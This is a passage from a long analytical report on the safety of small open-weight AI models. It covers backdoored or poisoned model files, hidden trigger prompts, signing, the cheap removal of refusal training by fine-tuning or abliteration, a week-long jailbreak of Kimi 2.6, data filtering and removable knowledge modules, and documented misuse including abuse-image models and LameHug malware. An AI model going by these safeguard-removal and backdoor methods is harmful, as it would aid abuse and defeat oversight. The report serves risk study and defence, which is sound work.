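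For most of the training, neighbouring stages are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the researcher would have to search less than 1% of the 300 billion training tokens. The cause might lie earlier if the model had learned the behaviour gradually, but this would still be a good place to start.

Saved stages also let outsiders repeat only part of the training. Souly and colleagues did this when they restarted a 6.9B Pythia model from halfway through its training and added their own documents. An auditor could use the same method to check a developer's honesty, by picking two stages at random, training from one to the other on the published data, and comparing the result with the published weights. The weights might not match exactly, but a large difference would suggest that the developer had used other data. Outsiders can't do this with Kimi K3 because its data and earlier stages are not public.

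### What is impractical to check in trillions of tokens

Nobody can read all the training data of a modern model. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to read the 19 trillion tokens used to train Apertus 1.5 8B. Another AI model could read them much faster, but even an 8B model would need about a third as much computing power as the original training took.

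Some filters need less computing power. Casper and colleagues describe one, designed to remove dangerous knowledge, that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A developer with plenty of text may not mind losing them, but an auditor looking for planted documents has to investigate every document the filter flags.

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the Apertus data contains about 19 billion documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 19 million false alarms, and an auditor might be looking for just 250 planted documents among them. An auditor who already knows a planted phrase can avoid this problem by searching for it.

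Planted documents may not contain the phrase that triggers the hidden behavior. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model to respond to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data. Public data is therefore much more useful for investigating a fault that someone has already noticed than for showing that a model has no hidden faults.

### Signed files and provenance

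Users can check whether a model file came from its supposed developer much more easily than they can find out what the model contains. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed why this check matters by altering a model to state falsehoods and uploading it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* notes that the altered model, PoisonGPT, looked just like the real one.

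Criminals have since used the same trick. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) says the attackers probably inflated these numbers. A program supplied with the model stole data from web browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. Six other pages offered similar programs, and several posed as compressed or adapted versions of popular models.

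Digital signatures can expose such fakes. A developer runs every file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer then lists the fingerprints and signs the list with a private key. A user recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, the user has the files that the developer signed.

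Microsoft and Nvidia recommended in October 2026 that organisations make this check before testing a model's behaviour. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes their reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise organisations to record an unsigned model as an open risk. They also recommend watching for changes to the sites that distribute a model, because a file that was safe last month may since have been replaced.

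BadEngram shows why the order matters. The altered Qwen model passed ordinary safety tests, but Fogel and colleagues' checking program compared its files with a signed list and rejected it immediately. The list had to cover the whole model because the main body of the network was unchanged.

Signatures help less with adapted models, which make up much of what the community publishes. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the new version can sign it, but users then have to decide whether to trust that person. Users could download the signed original and compress it themselves, which takes far less time than training. They can repeat someone else's fine-tuning only if that person has published the training examples and settings.

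A valid signature does not show that the original model was safe. The person who put the backdoor into xz signed the compromised releases with a genuine key, and the checking program used in the BadEngram study would likewise accept a model that was malicious when its developer signed it. Developers of fully open models can reduce this problem by also signing their training data and code, so that auditors know they are searching the right material, although the auditors would still have to find any planted text.

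## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Digital signatures can't stop users from altering their own copies of a model. Many users want to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and doing so takes very little time or money.

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The newspaper's report, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), also covers tests with the AI safety group Alice, in which an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The software's developer claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that he had removed the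 safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models.

Researchers had found the same weakness years earlier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of their experiments, including one from 2023 in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing time. The main change since then is that the work takes less skill. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it used to take someone more informed and persistent, but that the average person can now do it much more easily.

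People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can do this. So a volunteer who fine-tunes a model to summarise legal documents might publish a less safe version without knowing it, unless they retest its refusals first.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The model learned biology and chemistry from an enormous amount of text before its developer trained it on a much smaller number of refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study in which Jain and colleagues describe the usual result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. A little more training can remove this wrapper, which is much quicker than teaching the model the subject from scratch.

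Some developers have tried to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model through machine unlearning, which means adjusting the weights until the model does badly on a chosen subject. Researchers then attack the result by fine-tuning the model on that subject and counting the steps until the knowledge returns. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.

Inventors of these methods often report that their models resist thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked the models, even the best resisted for only several hundred steps. On the two processors that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks, 300 steps would take about half an hour. Methods that resist for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

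### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

If brief fine-tuning can restore a model's lost knowledge, it makes sense to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats.

As a stand-in for actual weapons instructions, the researchers used published knowledge about viruses and laboratory techniques. This knowledge is fairly harmless alone but overlaps with what someone making a weapon would need. They measured how much of it a model knew using WMDP-Bio, an existing set of expert-written questions.

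Their filter had two stages:

1. **A word list.** Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subjects, picked out specialist terms and checked whether each was relevant to biological risks. The final list had 6,178 terms. A simple program searched every training document for them, and about 92% of the web documents passed without further checks because they contained fewer than two.
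2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document in pieces and gave each piece a score from 0 to 1. If any piece scored above 0.0105, the filter removed the whole document.

The word list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but its terms were broad. A random sample includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics", so a health leaflet about flu jabs could easily contain two of them. The classifier was meant to spare such documents, but its threshold was so low that it still removed many it scored as almost certainly harmless.

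O'Brien and colleagues trained one model without the classifier, removing everything the word list flagged. This removed 8.42% of the web documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific text. Other models used the classifier in the final phase or throughout. Filtering with the word list and then the classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, would have removed only 0.94% of the web documents, so most of what the word list flagged was probably harmless.

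Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, used the same design as Pythia 6.9B, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on a little of their text twice to make up for what the filter had removed.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio is easy to cheat on. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged how likely each answer was without seeing the others.

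| Training data | Biological threats, multiple choice | Biological threats, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

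The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the answer choices were hidden. On the multiple-choice questions, their lead over chance was roughly half the unfiltered model's. That remaining lead could come from real knowledge or from skill at guessing.

General knowledge fell by less than two points in every case. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Standard tests could also miss some of the damage from removing a twelfth of the documents.

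A bigger reason for caution is that none of these models was very capable. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text. A model that learns more from each document might learn about a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether more capable models need more thorough filtering.

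### What filtering cost

Creating and running the full filter took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used to train one model. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably call this negligible.

Filtering looks less negligible in processor time, which is what a project usually pays for. The filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so filtering added about 18%. Much of the filtering time may have gone on searching for words, which doesn't need graphics processors, and a better-organised run could probably use much less GPU time. A project can also train several models on the same filtered text.

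The computing contract for all the project's training runs cost $476,000. That is a lot for a group of volunteers, but most of it paid for training rather than filtering.

### How much retraining the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the research papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the best unlearning methods did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure for the advantage of filtering over defences that developers add after training, but warns that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

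Even harmless retraining can undo some safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit-breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit-breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more about biological threats than before. This matters for community models because people constantly adapt them for harmless reasons.

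Still, 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle to someone with money. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and that a better attack might recover more knowledge.

One hope is that the material for retraining a model will be harder to get than the computing time. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, much of it for experts' work, and a collection of truly dangerous documents should be harder to assemble. But only one group has to assemble it, because that group can then share the collection or a model retrained on it.

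### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well.

Models with circuit-breaking resisted answering these questions even when given the text, and combining filtering with circuit-breaking gave the best overall protection against the attacks. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then also supplied the text.

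This weakness is growing more important because many AI agents can search the web, but it may be less serious than it sounds. Someone who can find the right paper, or give a model a tool that finds it, could also read the paper themselves. The model adds danger mainly if it can choose and combine sources better than the person could, and a model that lacks knowledge of the subject may be worse at this. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large ones.

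### What filtering can't remove

OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues describe the attempt as ineffective, citing OpenAI's own study of the model. They can't say exactly why, because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how much computing time they spent finding it. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the details of a filter matter a lot. Other companies also say they filter their training data, but without such details outsiders can't tell a good filter from a superficial one.

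Filtering also works less well against harms that take a certain attitude but hardly any specialist knowledge, such as insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful purposes than an unfiltered version, and examples of harmful answers in the prompt swayed it more easily. This may be because a model needs some idea of what abuse looks like in order to reject it. Ethayarajh similarly told the Financial Times that filtered models could be too "naive" to notice malicious use.

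Technical knowledge is more precise and usually comes from a small share of documents, so developers are more likely to find and remove it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes filtering as more promising for preventing help with weapons than for preventing offensive text. Removing a whole field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic within it, because the model may work out the missing topic from the surrounding science. Casper and colleagues note that models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document states.

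Computer security is probably the hardest case for filtering, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Developers could remove articles about attacks from the training data, but a model that writes good code would still recognize many of the mistakes that attackers look for, and removing the code too would ruin the model for programmers. Until there is better evidence that filtering can separate the two uses, a project that wants a useful coding model shouldn't count on it for safety.

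### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes useful knowledge away from everyone. A vaccine laboratory might need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public, and training a second model for the laboratory would roughly double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes training one model with the sensitive knowledge in a part that developers can delete. The company AE Studio did the research with Anthropic, and Amodei mentioned it in his July post for Anthropic as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

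The method is called GRAM. Language models have a block of weights in every layer that processes each token separately, and GRAM adds several smaller blocks, or modules, beside it. Each module belongs to one sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

*h*<sub>out</sub> = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + … + *m*<sub>N</sub>*E*<sub>N</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>).

Here, *h*<sub>in</sub> is the layer's input. *E*₁ is the main block, which is always on, so *m*₁ is 1. The other *E*s are the modules, each with an *m* of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

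During training, ordinary text updates the main weights in the usual way. Text about virology always updates the virology module, but it updates the main weights only some of the time (about half the time in the most realistic experiment). Most of the specialist knowledge therefore builds up in the module, and the developer removes it by deleting the module.

Roland and colleagues began with a tiny model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules and measured how well the model predicted stories about each. A score of 0.6 means the model predicted as well as an ordinary one 60% of the way through training. The model scored 0.99 on "alien encounters" with that topic's module on. With the deadlines module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, close to the 0.65 of a separate model trained without those stories. Both deadline scores are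 well above zero because stories about deadlines share most of their language with other stories.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an 800-million-parameter model trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. It had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module removed about as much ability in its subject as filtering that subject out of the training data. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, developers could make 16 versions of the model from a single training run. The method performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened as the models grew.

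In a test where some of the sensitive text was left unlabeled, GRAM removed the unwanted abilities far better than filtering did. This could be useful because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

There is less evidence that GRAM survives deliberate tampering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about 500,000 tokens of text, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but they expect someone with much more text to recover part of the knowledge from either kind of model. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which isn't the same as how much the models could help with an attack. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

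For an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. If the modules were only switched off, any user could switch them back on. The developer could still give the complete model to a few vetted laboratories, with the usual risk of a leak.

A community project might prefer a simpler version of the same idea. It could train the main model on filtered text, use LoRA to make a small add-on for each sensitive subject, and publish the model without the add-ons. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this worked about as well as GRAM at removing and retaining knowledge, provided the sensitive text was fully labeled.

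### What community projects can do

A community project that trains its own model can probably filter its data with little extra computation. If the word list flagged the same share of documents as in the original study, applying the *Deep Ignorance* filter to the 19 trillion tokens behind Apertus 1.5 8B would take about 0.3% of the computing operations used to train the model. That percentage is lower than it was there because Apertus trained on much more text for its size, while creating the filter takes the same amount of computation. O'Brien and colleagues have published their code and models, so another project could build on them.

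The human work of building a filter may be harder to pay for. The filtering project could use thousands of research papers that biologists had already sorted, but a project filtering out a different subject might have to pay experts to sort papers. The filtering project's main training text was also in English. A multilingual project like BLOOM would need word lists and labelled examples in many languages, or its model could learn from a French paper what the filter had removed in English.

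Developers may also discover that a filter has failed only after they finish training. Repeating the training could be expensive, and a team that relied on a public supercomputer might not get computing time for a second attempt. Testing the filter on a much smaller model first would make sense, though the test might not reveal everything that a larger model would learn.

Fully open projects have a further problem, because anyone with both the original text and the filter could run the filter and keep what it removes. That would give an attacker much of the training material that O'Brien and colleagues hope will be hard to find. They chose not to release their own collection of removed documents. A project could let a few trusted auditors examine the rejected text and publish only the rest, though this would make the project less open.

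Most community developers can't filter training data this way because they start from a finished model. They can only choose a filtered base model or rely on unlearning, which resists a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The developer of a filtered model also cannot make later users keep it filtered. A hospital might have a good reason to fine-tune it on medical papers about infections, but doing so would restore some of the missing knowledge, and anyone could use the new weights if the hospital published them. A licence could forbid this, but the developer would have trouble enforcing it against a careful hospital, and even more trouble against an anonymous attacker.

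Filtering would still limit what someone could gain from the kind of tampering the Financial Times tried. Someone who spent ten minutes removing a filtered model's refusals would get a model that answered questions on the filtered subject but contained little information about it. To get more out of it, they would have to find the right documents themselves or wait for someone else to publish a retrained copy.

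## How open models have been misused so far

Removing a model's refusals harms nobody until someone uses the altered model. Much of the worry about open-weight models is about harm that researchers predict from tests. Recorded harm is limited to cases in which investigators found criminal images, stolen files or other actual misuse and could identify the kind of model the people responsible had used.

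Misuse is best documented for image models, where small size did little to prevent abuse. There is much less evidence that text models have been misused, partly because private use is hard to observe.

### Image models and child sexual abuse material

Most modern image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it, so it can turn noise into a picture that matches a written description. OpenAI kept its early image generators on its own computers, but Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion in 2022.

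Offenders misused older tools, such as face-swapping programs, before the open-source diffusion models of 2021 and 2022. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls those models a step-change because they let people without technical skills do the same. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

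The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and gets it removed, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders because they run on the user's own machine, where no company moderates requests. IWF analysts have also seen offenders warn each other against cloud services for fear of being identified, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring by providers deters some criminals and that downloadable weights let them avoid it.

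In December 2025 the analysts found 202 adapted models on a single forum on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity. Some of the models imitated real children, including known victims of abuse. Offenders often make such models with LoRA, which an ordinary home computer can run. The files are small and work offline, so they are hard to remove from circulation.

These models are small by any reasonable definition. Companies built the originals, but private individuals adapted and shared them with one another. The abuse depended on the same cheap fine-tuning and free sharing that make community projects possible.

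### What the IWF's figures count

The IWF's totals have risen every year since 2024, but the mix of images and videos has changed a lot.

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | Over 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the published count |

The 2024 figure is the two-year total in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* minus the 2025 total of 8,029. The latest figure is from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

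IWF (2026) reports that its analysts found more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase is serious, but 2025 was a low year for still images. Several open-source video models came out that year, and the analysts think some offenders switched from pictures to videos. The monthly rate of still images in early 2026 was about 80% higher than in 2024.

The true numbers are probably larger. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains that analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (the information stored with the file) suggests it is, because even trained staff often can't tell by looking. Offenders also keep many models and images on private devices or exchange them over encrypted networks that the IWF can't see. But the yearly changes partly reflect where analysts chose to look and what the public reported.

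The totals also count AI imagery from every source, including closed services, so they show that the problem is growing but not how much of the growth comes from open models. The evidence that open models play a part comes from the tools analysts see offenders using and recommending. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse material the IWF finds.

Children's own reports have increased too. In the first half of 2026, a British removal service received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

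### Thousands of models that imitate real people

Adults are targets as well. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted published models for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* covers models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models.

Civitai hosted 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRA add-ons. Creators often used the tag loosely. One model, for example, imitated a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

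They then looked more closely at two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' newer Flux. They gathered 15,349 variants from both websites, leaving out those with few downloads, and read each name and description to judge whether the variant imitated a real person.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants that imitate a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
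| Of these, on Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |
| Of these, on Civitai | 799 | 1,085 |

About 96% of the variants that imitated someone imitated women. None of the model descriptions that the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

Uploads of models that imitate celebrities jumped in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out. Flux produced better pictures than earlier open models and was cheap to adapt. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated real people. Misuse rose soon after the release of a better model of the kind people could already run at home, so it is risky to rely on a small model's limited abilities to keep it safe.

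The study measures how easy these models are to get, not how much harm they have done, since a single download could lead to thousands of images or none. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, and they couldn't see models that people shared privately. They also couldn't tell how many of the models people used for sexual images. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to hide what a model was for.

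About 18% of the Civitai variants imitated real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, whereas Civitai's rules mainly covered the example images on display. Hugging Face's stricter rules may not explain the difference, because the researchers looked only at LoRA add-ons on Civitai but at all kinds of variants on Hugging Face, and the two sites attract different users.

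The data on uploaders better supports rules on hosting. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model, 1,397 had uploaded only one. The other half had therefore uploaded about 96% of the models, and one of them had uploaded 975. A site could prevent most such uploads by banning people after their first violation, if it could also stop them from opening new accounts.

Enforcement also seems to have worked where Civitai took it seriously. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models made to generate child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for realistic images of children. But offenders can share their models elsewhere, as they did on the forum that the IWF examined. The UK has made it a crime to adapt a model to generate such material.

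These figures support the judgement Kapoor and colleagues made in early 2024 that open image models add considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. Before AI, skilled people made such images with programs like Photoshop.

### An open coding model in malware

The best-known case involving an open text model is LameHug, a malicious program that CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, described in July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers emailed it to government bodies from hijacked accounts while posing as ministry officials. One version was disguised as an uncensored AI image generator.

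LameHug used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write commands for collecting documents and system information from infected computers, then sent what it found to the attackers. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists it as a tool that the hacking group APT28 has used against targets in Ukraine. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* says that Russian special services control the group. CERT-UA linked LameHug to APT28 only "with a moderate level of confidence", according to its alert, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*.

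The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 64 GB at 16 bits each, so it fits on a single data-centre processor and counts as small. But the attackers used a version that Alibaba had published, not one that a community had adapted.

LameHug sent requests to the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, much as a customer would use a closed model, so its operators didn't have to run the model themselves. The host could therefore have blocked the requests if it had recognised them as malicious.

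The model also probably did not make the attack much more harmful. Malicious programs were stealing documents long before language models existed, and the attackers could have written the commands in advance. The case is good evidence that hackers who probably work for a state have tried an open model in a real operation, but it does little to show that they needed one.

WormGPT is a better match for the worry about community-built models. It was a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails that someone advertised on a criminal forum in 2023. It was reportedly adapted from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had released two years earlier. At least one criminal apparently saw commercial value in a small model from a non-profit project. It is unclear how well WormGPT worked, since the claims about it came largely from the person selling it.

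Casper and colleagues cite more recent research that found other open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Models that don't refuse requests are also easy to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for models altered to remove their refusals. Many of their users are probably researchers or hobbyists who dislike refusals, so the number is weak evidence of criminal use.

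### Why most recorded crime involves closed models

RUSI judged in September 2026 that most documented criminal use had involved closed models, and its examples came from companies that run such models. Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw, and had high confidence that they had used AI to develop the attack. Anthropic reported growing use of models to write malicious software and steal passwords and data. OpenAI said it had disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police.

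This could mean that criminals prefer closed models, which are more capable and need no special hardware. But it could also reflect who can collect the evidence. OpenAI can read the conversations on its service, connect several accounts to one gang and publish a report. Nobody can do this for a model on a private laptop. Its use comes to light only if police seize the machine, an informant talks or the user makes a mistake.

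Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed services and another 1,000 run open models privately. If providers catch 10% of the first group and police uncover 1% of the second, the public record will contain 100 cases with closed models and 10 with open ones, even though the same number of criminals used each kind.

Detection rates are unknown, so nobody can use the recorded cases to estimate how much misuse actually occurs. Bengio and colleagues say that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own analyses. Those companies choose which cases to publish, and reporting the attackers they caught is good publicity for their monitoring.

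Image abuse is easier to document because offenders share the pictures. A picture's metadata sometimes lists the model and add-ons that produced it, although people can delete this information. A fraudulent email usually has no such trace, and its victim can't tell whether a person, ChatGPT or a private copy of Qwen wrote it. The LameHug program was an exception because it had to contact a named model on a public service.

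For these reasons, the record isn't enough to determine whether criminals use open or closed text models more. But keeping weights private doesn't prevent all misuse, since the companies' own reports describe many cases of it.

### What Anthropic found in September 2026

Monitoring can also uncover misuse before anyone gets hurt. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

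Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on computers it controls. The developer of a downloaded model would have seen nothing. This visibility is probably the clearest practical advantage of a closed model in the record.

Anthropic's disclosure still has limits. The words "could support" describe a possible use, and much legitimate work on viruses or toxins could also support a weapon. The disclosure is the company's own account, and Anthropic benefits when people see monitoring as valuable. A successful detection also doesn't show how many similar users the company missed. Some of the users it banned may have moved to an open-weight model, where Anthropic could no longer follow them.

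The case also complicates the usual comparison between open and closed models, because the recorded misuse happened on a closed service, in the field where people worry most about open weights. The closed service did give its operator a chance to notice and respond.

### Harm that nobody has documented

There appears to be no public record of investigators tracing a biological attack to an open-weight model. The evidence for this danger comes from tests and expert judgements of what a model might help someone do.

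Recent demonstrations are also evidence of possible rather than recorded harm. CBS News describes one in which the security company Mindgard spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, until it produced material about terrorism and weapons. Mindgard manipulated the model's instructions without needing to change the weights, and similar tricks work on closed models. The test shows that the safeguards were weak, but not that the answers were correct or that anyone has acted on such answers.

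There also appears to be no public case of a major cyberattack that succeeded only because the attackers had an open-weight text model. None of the cases here involve Apertus or Olmo, but that offers only some reassurance about their safety. Criminals have had less reason to try them because they are less capable than the leading models and probably have far fewer users.

The lack of a documented case is more reassuring when the harm would be easy to notice. A biological attack that made many people ill would be hard to overlook, although investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. Ten thousand slightly more convincing scam emails could easily go unnoticed. The most capable open-weight models are also only months old, so even a complete record of misuse would mostly cover weaker ones.

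## Do small open models help defenders more than attackers?

Records of misuse are only part of the evidence, because people also use open models to prevent harm. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A small model can therefore help defenders more than attackers only if defending a system takes less ability than attacking it, or if defenders get more out of the same model.

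Defenders have some advantages. A company knows how its own systems work, can let a model read all of its private code and can test a repair before relying on it. It also doesn't have to turn a flaw into a working attack, which is usually harder than finding the flaw. But the company has to worry about every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a cheap model has a 60% chance of spotting each one every time it is run. If the owner runs it once and fixes the 12 flaws it finds, an attacker who then runs the same model once has about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the remaining eight. If the owner instead runs it five times, the model has about a 1% chance of missing any given flaw every time, so the owner can probably find and fix all 20.

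Cheap models make this kind of repetition affordable. However, the example only holds if the model misses flaws by chance. If a flaw is too subtle for the model, a hundred runs won't reveal it, and an attacker with a stronger model may still find it.

### AISLE's test of cheap models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a group of organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Within two days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could spot some of the same flaws. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for this kind of work.

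AISLE started with a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of the main examples in Anthropic's announcement. The flaw could give an attacker complete control of a machine that used a certain file-sharing service. AISLE gave eight models the function (a self-contained piece of code) containing the flaw, explained where the function's input came from, and asked each model to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

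Only four of the eight models are clearly both small and open-weight: the two gpt-oss models, Qwen3 32B, and Gemma 4 31B. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Google offers Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only as a service.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder to find because it depended on how the program compared very large numbers. AISLE gave an A+ to gpt-oss-120b, which also proposed the right repair. It gave gpt-oss-20b a C, and it gave Qwen3 32B an F for classifying the code as sound.

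The ranking changed again when AISLE showed the models a short program that looked unsafe but wasn't. gpt-oss-20b was right, while gpt-oss-120b and most of the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. But AISLE tested each skill with only one piece of code, so another example could easily have produced a different ranking.

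### The same models on repaired code

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE agreed that the test was fair and ran both versions through its models, completing three runs with six of them.

| Model | Correct on the flawed code | Correct on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
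| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
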